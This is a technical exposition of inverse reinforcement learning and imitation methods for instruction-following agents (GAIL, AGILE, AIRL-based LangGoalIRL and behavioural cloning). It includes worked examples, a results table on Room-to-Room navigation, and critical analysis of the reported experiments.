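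Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible discriminator can only guess, so it outputs 0.5 for all states and actions. In the two-room example, suppose the expert and the agent both go to the kitchen eight times out of ten. A visit to either room is then equally likely to come from the expert or the agent, so the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both rooms. Maximum-entropy IRL ends with the kitchen's reward 1.39 higher than the bedroom's. Only the maximum-entropy reward would be useful for training another agent.

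In practice, discriminators rarely reach that point, and the discriminator that remains when training stops may still contain useful information about the goal. The objection is strongest against basic GAIL, which was designed to produce a policy, not a reward.

Maximum-entropy IRL doesn't fully guarantee that the reward will transfer either, since it leaves the function Φ undetermined. LC-RL reduces the problem by fitting one reward to many houses, and probably also by leaving the action out of the network, but neither step ensures transfer. In the experiments, a version of GAIL with exact planning matched LC-RL in the training houses but did worse in new ones, as expected from the argument.

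A second, practical reason for avoiding the discriminator was that adversarial training can be unstable, because the classifier and the agent both keep changing. When such a system fails, it is hard to tell whether the network produced the wrong reward for the command, the agent failed to explore, or the training itself became unstable. Exact planning rules out the last two causes during training. This makes LC-RL a good way to study whether a network can learn rewards from language, which was the main purpose of the work.

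Research outside language offers some support for exact calculation. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found in experiments that an exact algorithm learned better rewards than approximate ones. The algorithm was also fast enough for a large dataset of driver behaviour on the Pittsburgh road network, which had over 300,000 states, so exact methods can be used on problems larger than toy grids.

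However, they need a list of states and known dynamics. For a wheeled robot in a building, a floor plan provides much of both, and Fu and colleagues reasonably argue that many training sites are easy to map. Both are much harder to obtain for a robot arm, whose joints move continuously and whose fingers can slip. A later method for robot arms instead estimates the second half of the gradient from sampled trajectories. Listing the states is also infeasible for a home where people move dozens of objects, even with a perfect map, because each object multiplies the number of states.

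## Training the reward as a discriminator against the agent

A discriminator learns from the states an agent visits, so it does not need a list of states or known dynamics. Bahdanau and colleagues used one to train instruction-following agents from goal states alone. Their method, Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples (AGILE), adapts GAIL, which does not use language.

### Imitation by fooling a classifier

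In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) objected that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a lot of computation and produces a reward, when people often want a policy. They asked which policy results from running maximum-entropy IRL and then training an agent on the learned reward. If the reward can be any function of state and action, with no penalty for complexity, the result is the policy whose occupancy equals the expert's. The learned reward then serves only to enforce that match, so GAIL trains the policy to match the expert's occupancy directly.

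Matching the expert's occupancy exactly would be a bad target in practice. A few recorded trajectories cover a tiny part of a large environment, and a policy with the same occupancy could never enter any other state. Ho and Ermon therefore minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a smoother measure of how much two distributions differ. Up to a constant, it equals the best possible classifier's score at telling the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so an agent that lowers this score is getting closer to the expert.

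GAIL looks for a balance point of the expression

E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the agent, not the expert, produced this state and action. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its actions are, and λ is the weight on the entropy. The discriminator is trained to increase the expression, and the agent is trained to decrease it. In each round, the agent acts for a while, the discriminator takes one gradient step on the new data, and the policy takes a small reinforcement learning step with −log D as the reward for each action.

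In the two-room example, suppose the expert goes to the kitchen eight times out of ten and the agent still chooses at random. The best discriminator gives the kitchen 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.38 and the bedroom 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71. The costs are about −0.96 and −0.34, so the agent starts going to the kitchen more often. Once it goes there eight times out of ten, the two costs are equal, and changing its choices would not lower its expected cost.

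Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on one task, Reacher. GAIL also needs many steps in the simulator, about as many as training an expert from the true reward.

Whether this counts as inverse reinforcement learning depends on whether one cares about the policy or the reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) presents GAIL as equivalent to solving an IRL problem and then running reinforcement learning, which is right about the policy. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that GAIL isn't fully an IRL method because it does not recover the reward function. This is a problem for learning instruction-conditioned rewards, since AGILE is supposed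 to produce a discriminator worth keeping.

### A classifier for finished instructions

Another reason to rely on goal states is that expert trajectories may be hard to get when an instruction is vague, according to *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*, a 2018 workshop paper by Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues.

AGILE's discriminator D(s, ℓ) takes a state and an instruction and estimates the probability that the state fulfils the instruction. Its positive examples are the pairs (ℓ, g) in a fixed dataset, where g is a goal state. Its negative examples come from a replay buffer, a store of states that the agent has recently visited, each paired with the instruction the agent was trying to follow at the time. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

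L = E_buffer[−log(1 − D(s, ℓ))] + E_data[−log D(g, ℓ)].

A goal state from the dataset that D rates at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a state from the agent's buffer with the same rating adds 2.3. To lower the loss, D must rate the dataset's goal states high and the agent's states low. AGILE leaves the highest-rated part of the buffer out of the negative examples because some of those states are real successes.

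The agent's reward at each step is

r(s, ℓ) = 1 if D(s, ℓ) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then trains on this reward as it would on any other. An agent that reaches a goal state early and stays there receives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, which gives it an incentive to finish quickly and not undo the result.

Suppose the instruction is to put a red circle above a blue square, and the discriminator has so far learned only that the two should be close together. The agent can then collect rewards by dropping the circle to the left of the square. Those states go into the buffer as negatives. No picture in the dataset shows the circle on the left, so the discriminator can lower its rating for that position without increasing its loss on the positives, and the agent has to look for something better. The agent's mistakes thus become training examples for the distinctions the discriminator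 has missed.

The policy and the discriminator train at the same time. In the experiments, fifteen parallel processes trained the policy with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while another trained the discriminator on batches with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues found it crucial to cap the size of the discriminator's weights after every update.

### How AGILE departs from GAIL

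The most obvious change from GAIL is that AGILE gives the instruction to both the discriminator and the policy. GAIL learns one skill from one set of demonstrations, whereas AGILE trains a single agent to follow all the instructions in the data. What the agent learns about "red" from one instruction can help it follow another.

AGILE's discriminator also classifies single states without actions, so it needs only the final state of a completed task. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) describes a version of GAIL that omits actions too, but its discriminator takes transitions from one state to the next as input, so it still needs recordings of the expert performing the task.

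This change means that Ho and Ermon's theory no longer applies. The agent begins each episode with the blocks scattered and has to pass through many unfinished states, so its occupancy can never equal a collection of finished arrangements, nor would that be desirable. AGILE's discriminator is probably better understood as a goal classifier that gets its negative examples from the agent than as a measure of the distance between two occupancies.

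The last difference is the threshold, on which Bahdanau and colleagues later corrected themselves. They had taken the GAIL reward to be log D and argued that it would penalize the agent in states on the way to the goal. A state with D = 0.001 would earn −6.9, and the reward would fall without limit as D approached zero. In their tests, dropping the logarithm was crucial to AGILE's performance, and using D itself as the reward worked about as well as the threshold.

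In their appendix, they concede that log D was the wrong formula. In GAIL, the agent minimises log D, and D is high for the agent's behaviour, whereas in AGILE the agent maximises a reward, and D is high for the expert's examples. After adjusting for both differences, the GAIL reward in AGILE's notation is −log(1 − D). A state with D = 0.001 then gets a reward of about 0.001, and one with D = 0.999 gets 6.9. Unfinished states no longer receive a large penalty, so the original objection no longer applies.

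Bahdanau and colleagues never ran AGILE with the corrected formula, though they expect it would work. Their experiment therefore shows that log D is a poor reward for this problem, but does not test GAIL's actual reward. The threshold could still have an advantage, because it gives the same reward of 1 to a real goal state rated at 0.6 and a state the discriminator wrongly rates at 0.999. With −log(1 − D), the wrongly rated state earns about 7.5 times as much as the real goal state, which might steer the agent towards the discriminator's most confident mistakes.

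### Spatial relations on a small grid

The test environment, GridLU, is a simulated 5 by 5 grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent can walk around, pick up a block and drop it somewhere else. The policy and the discriminator each receive an image of the whole grid.

In the first task, GridLU-Relations, the agent has to bring about one of five spatial relations: directly north, south, east or west of something, or in the same place. A formal grammar generates 990 instructions. In 150 of them the agent itself has to move into position, and in the other 840 it has to bring one block to another. The instruction about the red circle looks like this:

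NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE))).

Each episode also includes one irrelevant block, lasts 30 steps, and succeeds if the final state fulfils the instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues programmed the true reward for this task so they could check AGILE against it, but AGILE had to learn from the goal states that "north" means the very next square.

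AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the best agent with access to the true reward. That agent also had an additional training objective called reward prediction, in which it replays the states just before a reward and predicts whether the reward will come. Bahdanau and colleagues ran each experiment five times and trained each agent for 500 million steps, which would take a physical robot almost 16 years at one action per second. Reinforcement learning from the true reward needed just as much training here, so the learned reward wasn't the cause. Using goal states saves people the work of demonstrating the task, but it doesn't reduce the amount of practice the agent needs.

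These scores come from a neural module network, which has a small module for each word and connects the modules according to the structure of the instruction. For the red circle, the output of the "circle" module goes into the "red" module and from there into "NorthFrom", so the network doesn't have to work out which colour belongs to which shape. To see how much this mattered, Bahdanau and colleagues also trained AGILE with an LSTM that processes the instruction as a sequence of symbols. This version reached 97.5% and trained almost as fast as an LSTM agent given the true reward and reward prediction. Building in the grammar evidently helps a little, but AGILE can do without it on this task.

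They also held out 10% of the instructions from both the goal states and the agent's practice. The trained agent did as well on these as on the rest. Since the language has only 12 words that need a module, each presumably occurred in many of the training instructions, so the test is about combining familiar words in new ways. It tests the policy more than the reward, because the agent carried out the held-out instructions without further training, and the discriminator only helps an agent while it is learning. The result shows that AGILE can produce a policy that generalises, which is somewhat surprising given the argument that knowledge of the "what" should generalise better than knowledge of the "how".

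AGILE needed many goal states to learn a language of only 12 words. With 8,000 examples, or about eight per instruction, the agent succeeded in more than half of episodes, and it needed about 130,000 to reach its best performance. These figures slightly overstate performance, because Bahdanau and colleagues report the highest success rate at any point in training for each amount of data. A simulator can generate 130,000 goal states with almost no effort, but people labelling photographs would take much longer.

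### Why the learned reward trained the agent faster

An agent trained on the true reward without reward prediction learned more slowly than AGILE. This is odd, because AGILE learns from an imperfect copy of that reward. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the copy's early errors act as a curriculum.

The true reward is 0 everywhere except in a goal state, and an agent that moves at random rarely reaches one. During the first 20 million steps, AGILE's discriminator had a false positive rate of 20 to 50%, depending on how much of the buffer it used as negatives. Its false negative rate was below 3%, so it rarely withheld a reward that the agent had earned. Some false positives could help the agent learn. For example, if the agent gets a reward for dropping the red circle anywhere near the blue square, it learns to pick up the circle and carry it, and it has most of the skill it needs by the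 time the discriminator becomes stricter.

The explanation is plausible, and Bahdanau and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. The errors and the fast learning happened together, and they didn't run an experiment to separate the two. One such experiment would be to save the discriminator at the end of training and use it to train a new agent from scratch. By then its accuracy was 99.5%, so the early errors would be gone. If those errors caused the fast learning, the new agent should learn about as slowly as one trained with the true reward. The only agent they trained against a frozen discriminator had already learned the task and was adapting to a change in the environment.

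That missing experiment also matters for reusing the reward later, which is the usual reason to learn one. If AGILE's speed depends on the errors its discriminator makes during training, people who reuse the finished reward won't get that speed.

In the same experiments, when Bahdanau and colleagues kept more of the agent's states as negatives, the discriminator became accurate sooner and the agent's success rate also rose sooner, although both got worse later. If the agent benefited mainly from the discriminator's errors, a discriminator that made fewer errors sooner should have helped less at first. The agent may need only a short period of generous rewards, or most errors of a poorly trained discriminator may not help. The settings may also simply have suited AGILE better, since the agent trained on the true reward used the same learning rate and other settings as AGILE's policy.

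Bahdanau and colleagues also suggest that the discriminator learns a form of shaped reward, which gives the agent hints before it reaches the goal, and that it might help even where a true but sparse reward exists. Strictly defined, shaping adds only terms that cannot change which policy is best, like the Φ terms of inverse reinforcement learning. But the discriminator's false positives can change the best policy, because an agent could stay in a state that the discriminator wrongly accepts and collect rewards there for the rest of the episode. Only the discriminator's continued training prevents this.

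AGILE's advantage is only over plain A3C. When reward prediction was added, the agent trained on the true reward learned about as fast as AGILE and ended slightly ahead, so other methods can also overcome a sparse reward.

### Arrangements without a programmed reward

AGILE is meant for tasks where nobody has written a program to check the answers. GridLU-Relations had such a program, which made it a convenient test, but Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately didn't write one for the second task, GridLU-Arrangements. Its 36 instructions describe arrangements of four blocks, such as a square, a line, a circle or just a connected group, and some also specify a colour. A generator produced 100,000 example goal states by shifting, rotating, reflecting and recolouring the basic shapes. These were about 0.03% of the correct goal states, so the discriminator had to recognise shapes in positions and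 surroundings that weren't in those examples.

Half of the episodes began with four blocks of one colour. The other half began with four blocks each of two colours, and the agent had to build the shape from the colour in the instruction, with the other blocks in the way. Bahdanau and colleagues had no true reward from which to compute a success rate, so they trained with ten random seeds and picked the agent that earned the most reward from its own discriminator. They then judged by eye whether the shape was right in the final state of 200 episodes.

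The agent built the correct shape in 58% of the episodes. It succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks, but only 24% with eight. The 92% is a good result for shapes that nobody had defined for the agent in code. But these figures are for the best of ten agents, chosen by the reward each received from its own discriminator. Choosing this way is risky because the reward could be high either because the agent is good or because its discriminator accepts incorrect shapes.

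According to Bahdanau and colleagues, the agent in the eight-block episodes tended towards the right shape, but blocks of the other colour got in its way and it could not recover. That would make the low score a failure of the policy. The reward might also have failed, if the discriminator accepted incomplete shapes when the grid was crowded. Telling these apart would require the discriminator's ratings of the failed episodes, or the score of an agent with a true reward on the same task, but there was no such agent. Fu and colleagues chose exact planning partly to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

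The simulator also made the discriminator's job easier than it would be with a real camera. AGILE's positives and negatives were drawn in the same style by the same simulator, so they differed mainly in how the blocks were arranged. If the goal states were photographs taken by people and the negatives came from a robot's camera, the discriminator could separate them by the camera angle, or by whether the robot's arm was visible, and learn nothing about the instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues raise both problems and suggest borrowing from methods for imitating an expert seen from a third-person view.

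Both tasks used artificial language. A symbol such as NorthFrom always has the same meaning, and there are no synonyms, spelling mistakes or instructions that fail to match their goal state. The LSTM's 97.5% shows that AGILE can learn without being told the structure of an instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues also take it as a sign that AGILE could work with natural language, but the LSTM learned from strings from the same small grammar, which is much easier than learning from what people write.

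## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning from human-written instructions

LC-RL and AGILE learned from program-generated commands. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, used instructions people wrote for routes through real buildings. Their method, LangGoalIRL, fits a maximum-entropy reward as LC-RL does, but replaces exact planning with an acting agent and a discriminator, as in AGILE. They call it the first IRL algorithm to work with human-written instructions in a realistic visual environment. The symbolic systems had also used human-written commands, but they read object positions directly from a simulator.

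### Directions through 90 buildings

The data come from Room-to-Room, a collection of panoramic photographs from fixed viewpoints in 90 homes, offices, churches and hotels. At each viewpoint the agent receives 36 images that cover its whole surroundings. It can then stop or move to one of at most 13 neighbouring viewpoints.

The makers of the dataset picked pairs of viewpoints, computed the shortest path between them, and had three Mechanical Turk workers write directions for each path. This produced 7,189 routes and 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. Descriptions of the same route can differ a lot. For one that leads into a living room, the first worker mentions a purple wall, the second green sofas, and the third a TV and a doorway. The "expert" is a shortest-path algorithm whose routes the workers described afterwards.

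An agent following route instructions has to keep track of its progress, so Zhou and Small define the state s as everything the agent has seen on its route so far. An LSTM condenses this history into 512 numbers. Exact planning is impractical because there are so many possible histories. If each viewpoint led to four others, for example, ten moves could produce over a million of them.

They pretrained this LSTM by behavioural cloning and froze it, because a state description that changed during training would have complicated the problem. All the methods they compare use the same LSTM, so even the learned rewards rely on features from predicting the expert's actions.

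### A discriminator with a reward inside it

LangGoalIRL builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues developed without language. With the instruction added, the discriminator is

D(s, a, s′, ℓ) = exp(f(s, a, s′, ℓ)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′, ℓ)) + π(a | s, ℓ)).

Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, the reverse of GAIL's convention. The agent's probability π is already known, so the discriminator only has to learn f. In effect, exp(f) estimates the probability that the expert would take the action.

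In the two-room example, once the agent goes to the kitchen as often as the expert, eight times out of ten, both GAIL's and AIRL's discriminators output 0.5 for both rooms. GAIL's discriminator then holds nothing worth reusing. AIRL's discriminator outputs 0.5 only when exp(f) equals π, so f is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the kitchen and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the bedroom. The difference is 1.39, the same as in maximum-entropy IRL.

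The formula also makes exact planning unnecessary. LC-RL has to plan to find out where the best policy for the current reward would go. When AIRL's discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, f changes in the direction

E_expert[(1 − D) ∇f] − E_agent[D ∇f].

The second average is over steps the agent has taken, so a batch of recorded steps is enough to estimate it without a map. If the agent still chooses between the two rooms at random and f is ln 0.5 for both, D is 0.5 everywhere. The kitchen's gradient is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.15, and the bedroom's is −0.15. The exact maximum-entropy gradient would be ±0.3, twice as large and in the same direction.

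For this to work, the agent's behaviour has to stay close to what the planner would have computed. AIRL trains the agent on the reward

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π.

Over a trajectory, this sums to the total f plus a bonus for varied behaviour, which is the quantity the maximum-entropy policy maximises. Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum-entropy gradient when the agent is optimal for the current f. During training the agent is always somewhat short of optimal, so AIRL lacks the exactness of LC-RL, but it works without a map.

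### Separating the reward from the route

If f were a single network, it would end up scoring each action by how likely the expert is to take it, which is little better than a copy of the policy. AIRL therefore splits it into two parts:

f(s, a, s′, ℓ) = g(s, a, ℓ) + γ h(s′, ℓ) − h(s, ℓ).

The reward to keep is g, while h plays the same role as the function Φ in the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose h is 0.9 one step from the fruit bowl, 0.81 two steps away and 0.729 three steps away, with a discount factor of 0.9. For an agent two steps away, the h terms contribute 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 if it moves closer and 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15 if it moves away. These terms already explain why the expert doesn't walk away from the bowl, so g only has to reward being at the bowl.

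Training is not guaranteed to separate the networks' roles this cleanly. AIRL is guaranteed to recover a transferable reward only if, among other conditions, g ignores the action, but LangGoalIRL's g takes the action as input.

LangGoalIRL also differs from AIRL in how it trains the agent. It uses only g as the reward, and its reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for varied behaviour and adjusts the size of that bonus during training. Leaving out h shouldn't change which policy is best, but the adjustable bonus weakens the link between the scale of the reward and how often the expert makes mistakes.

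The negative examples come from a replay buffer that holds a million steps, as many as the agent takes in a whole training run, so the discriminator keeps learning from the agent's early mistakes. Fu and colleagues had mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds of training because they found that a reward can otherwise "forget" the signal it gave an earlier policy. The drawback is that most of the buffer comes from older policies, whereas the derivation assumes samples from the current one.

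Both g and h receive the instruction through attention. The network compares the current state with each word, gives each word a weight, and passes on the weighted average of the word vectors. The weights can change along the route, favoring words about the hallway while the agent is there and words about where to stop as it nears the end. LC-RL instead compresses the command into one fixed vector, which is probably good enough for "go to the cup" but less so for 29 words of directions.

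### A model that writes instructions

The training set has only 14,025 human-written instructions, and none of them describe the agent's own routes. Zhou and Small therefore train a second model, called a goal generator, to write an instruction for any given trajectory.

A route has many good descriptions, as the purple wall and the green sofas show. The generator represents the choice among them with a random vector z of 128 numbers. It computes a mean and a variance from the trajectory, draws z from the corresponding normal distribution, and then writes the instruction word by word from z and the trajectory. It always picks the most probable next word, so all the variety comes from z.

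During training, a further network q sees the human-written instruction as well as the trajectory and estimates which z would lead to it. The generator maximises

E_q[log p(ℓ | z, τ)] − KL(q(z | τ, ℓ) ‖ p(z | τ)).

The first term rewards reproducing the worker's instruction. The second penalizes the difference between the distribution of z given the instruction and its distribution given the trajectory alone. Without this penalty, q could encode the worker's wording in values of z that the generator would never draw when given only a trajectory.

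LangGoalIRL uses the generator in three ways. Before training, the generator writes two extra instructions for the expert path paired with each human-written instruction, and these also count as expert data. Success in the training buildings was 0.503 with no extra instructions, 0.525 with one, 0.530 with two and 0.528 with three, so adding more than one made little difference.

The second use of the generator is to relabel the agent's own paths. If the agent is supposed to go to the bedroom and ends up in the bathroom, its path is a negative example for the original instruction. The generator then describes where the agent actually went, and the path becomes a positive example for that description. Half of the discriminator's positive examples come from relabelled paths. Since the same path now appears with both labels, the discriminator has to use the instruction to classify it. But this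 didn't help on its own, because the discriminator could recognise the generated text.

The agent also uses these new descriptions as practice instructions. In half of its episodes, it tries to follow one of them, which produces another path to describe. It therefore practises on far more instructions than people wrote, but all of the new ones describe places it has reached.

All three uses depend on the generator describing paths correctly. In one of Zhou and Small's examples, the worker's instruction takes the agent through a bedroom into a bathroom, and the generated instruction leaves out the bedroom. An omission like this is fairly harmless, but a wrong landmark would teach the discriminator to reward the wrong thing.

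They give only one overall measure, BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written ones. Their generator reached 0.341 in the training buildings and 0.316 in new ones. Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019) had used a similar generator in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments* to produce extra training data. *FOAM* (2022) reports similar BLEU scores for that generator, 0.324 and 0.311.

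Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, had people follow the instructions from Tan and colleagues' generator. In the training buildings, people reached the right place 47.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for human-written instructions and 58.9% for human-written instructions in which the researchers had randomly swapped words such as "left" and "right". Zhao and colleagues found BLEU ineffective for judging such instructions, so the similar BLEU scores don't show that Zhou and Small's generator was equally poor, but they give little reason to think it was much better.

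Imperfect instructions can still be useful for training. Tan and colleagues' agent improved from 0.465 to 0.482 in new buildings when it also trained on generated instructions, and to 0.522 when they randomly removed visual features to imitate new buildings. Later generators are much better. In *Less is More* (2021), people succeeded 70.8% of the time with generated instructions and 74.9% with human-written ones. LangGoalIRL might therefore well improve with a newer generator.

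### How well the agent follows directions

Zhou and Small trained agents in 61 buildings and tested them on new routes in those buildings ("seen") and in 11 other buildings ("unseen"). An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the route's end, whatever path it took. The figures from their own experiments are averages over eight training runs of a million steps each.

| Method | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
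|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.445 | 0.300 |
| LC-RL with sampling | 0.359 | 0.216 |
| AGILE | 0.231 | 0.253 |
| Base method with hindsight experience replay | 0.464 | 0.306 |
| Base method, without the generator | 0.449 | 0.308 |
| Full LangGoalIRL | 0.530 | 0.357 |
| Full LangGoalIRL after practice in the unseen buildings | – | 0.491 |
| "Upper bound" from Tan and colleagues | 0.621 | 0.645 |

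The full method clearly beats the others that Zhou and Small ran. It outperforms cloning by 8.5 percentage points in seen buildings and 5.7 in unseen ones, while results typically vary by about one point between runs.

The base method, which has the AIRL discriminator, the split reward and the attention, beats cloning by only 0.4 points in seen buildings and 0.8 in unseen ones. Zhou and Small take its learning curve, which stays above cloning after about 200,000 steps, as evidence that inverse reinforcement learning is better than cloning, but gaps this small could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement over cloning comes from adding the generator, which the cloning baseline didn't have.

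Hindsight experience replay also uses the generator to relabel the agent's paths, but only to train the policy. It barely changed the results. Zhou and Small conclude that the reward function has to generalize to new instructions before practising on them can help the agent, and this seems right.

The comparison with the earlier methods is weaker than it looks in the table, because both are re-implementations under different conditions. "LC-RL with sampling" replaces exact planning, the central feature of LC-RL, with AIRL and soft actor-critic. According to Zhou and Small, it differs from their base method only in lacking attention. The gap between 0.359 and 0.449 is therefore good evidence that attention helps with long instructions, but weak evidence of how LC-RL performs when it can plan exactly.

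Zhou and Small trained AGILE for a million steps, while Bahdanau and colleagues had trained it for 500 million on a 5 by 5 grid. Zhou and Small suggest that AGILE's yes-or-no reward was too sparse, which would be a serious handicap with so little training. The short run is reasonable because they were testing how much each method can learn from limited training, but AGILE might have done much better with more steps.

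The "upper bound" agent, from Tan and colleagues, is trained with a reward for stopping near the true end of the route, and it practises on shortest paths from all over the training buildings. LangGoalIRL has neither the true end points nor those extra paths. The two figures in the table also describe different agents. The 0.645 is for an agent that had already practised in the unseen buildings, and without that practice the figure is 0.522. The fair comparisons in unseen buildings are therefore 0.357 with 0.522, and 0.491 with 0.645.

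The cloning baseline is a more serious problem. Zhou and Small say that without the extra information, Tan and colleagues' model would perform like their own cloning baseline. But Tan and colleagues also tested plain behavioural cloning, which follows the demonstrated paths and doesn't need that information. Its success rate was 0.484 in seen buildings and 0.436 in unseen ones. The unseen figure is well above the 0.300 Zhou and Small report for cloning, and also above the 0.357 they report for full LangGoalIRL. Tan and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking success in the same unseen buildings, which inflates their result somewhat, but probably not by 13 points. Zhou and Small's experiment therefore shows that the generator improved their own system, but not that the system beats well-tuned cloning.

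These figures also don't test the learned reward by itself. The agent in the unseen buildings follows the policy it learned elsewhere, without further training. Zhou and Small didn't freeze g and train a new agent on it, which is how one would check whether the reward is useful by itself.

### Practising in a new building

LangGoalIRL can also prepare for a particular building without any human-written instructions or demonstrations from it. It can't reuse the old instructions, since one like "go downstairs" makes no sense in a building without stairs.

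Zhou and Small first use cloning to train a policy that receives no instruction. It learns what expert routes generally look like, for instance that they continue through a doorway rather than circling a room. This policy then produces 15,000 paths in the unseen buildings, and the generator describes each one. The agent and the discriminator train for another million steps with these pairs as expert demonstrations.

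This raised success from 0.357 to 0.491, closing about three quarters of the gap to the seen buildings. Adding more paths helped, with diminishing returns. Success was 0.452 with 5,000 paths and 0.496 with 20,000. The paths also had to look like expert routes. When Zhou and Small replaced them with 15,000 random walks that avoided places already visited, success was 0.347, slightly worse than with no practice.

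When they added 20,000 such paths in the seen buildings, success rose only from 0.530 to 0.543. The large gain in the unseen buildings therefore comes mostly from the agent becoming familiar with those buildings. The 0.491 is a fair estimate for a household robot that works in one home for years, but it doesn't measure how well the agent performs in a building it has never entered.

Such practice also takes about 90,000 steps per building (a million steps over 11 buildings), which is feasible in a simulator made of photographs but would take a physical robot a long time. To build such a simulator for a real home, someone would have to photograph the rooms and record which viewpoints connect.

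The benefit doesn't seem to depend on learning a reward. Tan and colleagues' agent gained 12.3 points from practising on generated instructions in the same unseen buildings, close to LangGoalIRL's gain of 13.4. It learned by imitation and from a reward computed from the end point of each generated route, without a discriminator.

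## The case for cloning the demonstrated actions

Tan and colleagues' agent managed without a learned reward, and behavioural cloning manages without any reward at all. A demonstration already contains a suitable action for every situation the expert was in. A network can therefore learn the policy π(a | o, ℓ) by supervised learning, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. Training minimises

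L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ),

where the sum runs over all steps of all demonstrations, and o includes earlier images if the task needs them. A step where the network gives the expert's action a probability of 0.7 adds 0.36 to the loss, and one where it gives 0.1 adds 2.3. For continuous actions, such as the joint speeds of a robot arm, a common alternative is the squared distance between the predicted action and the expert's.

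LC-RL in effect minimises the same loss as cloning. Ignoring discounting, the maximum-entropy model defines the probability of a demonstration as the product of its action probabilities and factors for the dynamics, which the network cannot change. LC-RL computes the action probabilities by planning with a reward, while cloning gets them directly from the network. Someone who only wants the actions can therefore reasonably question the need for a reward.

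### What cloning avoids

The neural reward methods all need something to stop the reward from rising everywhere. Cloning doesn't have this problem, because the probabilities of the actions in a given situation add up to 1. Raising the probability of "turn left" lowers the total for the other actions, so cloning needs no negative examples.

Cloning needs one stage of training, on a fixed dataset. It needs no map, simulator or practising agent, and it avoids the instability of training a discriminator and an agent against each other. Yao and colleagues describe cloning as a way to bypass both the large amount of practice that reinforcement learning needs and the work of designing rewards.

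A cloned policy can also act immediately in a new house, without further training there, an advantage that Fu and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for a hospital robot, for example, which cannot learn its way around by trial and error because it would bump into beds.

### How mistakes compound

The classic objection to cloning is that the policy learns only from situations the expert encountered. After a mistake, the robot may be in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors lead to a bound that grows with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps in the task.

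Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and each step can cost at most 1. The chance of a mistake somewhere along the route is then at most Tε, and one mistake can spoil at most T steps, so

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy.

For example, suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and gets every action wrong after its first mistake. On a 30-step route it takes 4.2 wrong actions on average, compared with 0.3 if it could carry on normally after each mistake. On a 60-step route the average is 15.2, so doubling the length multiplies the number of wrong actions by 3.6.

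Most mistakes in a house are less serious. A robot that turns the wrong way can turn back. Suppose an expert who took over after a mistake could always limit the added loss to 2. A 1% error rate would then add at most 2 × 30 × 0.01 = 0.6 to the loss over 30 steps. But this calculation assumes a 1% error rate in the situations that the robot itself gets into, and cloning has no data from those.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing data. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state it reaches, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. This is easy when the expert is a route planner in a simulator but much harder when the expert is a person, who would have to say what they would do at each step after the policy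 takes a wrong turn.

### A guarantee without the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning is better than this analysis suggests. They prove that if a policy π̂ minimises the logarithmic loss on n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here J is the expected total reward, |Π| is the number of different policies the network can represent, and the total reward of any trajectory lies between 0 and R. The formula does not include the horizon.

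The proof counts runs with at least one mistake, not individual mistakes. The clone and the expert go through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is in control. The error measured on the expert's trajectories therefore also applies to the clone's. A run without disagreement earns the expert's reward, and a run with any disagreement earns at most R less.

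The chance of a disagreement doesn't have to grow with the horizon either. In the simplest case, the learner keeps a policy only if it matches the expert at every step of every demonstration. A policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere on 10% of routes has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 chance of matching 100 demonstrations. Even among a thousand such policies, the chance that any of them matches all 100 is below 3%. These probabilities are the same whether the routes have 30 steps or 300.

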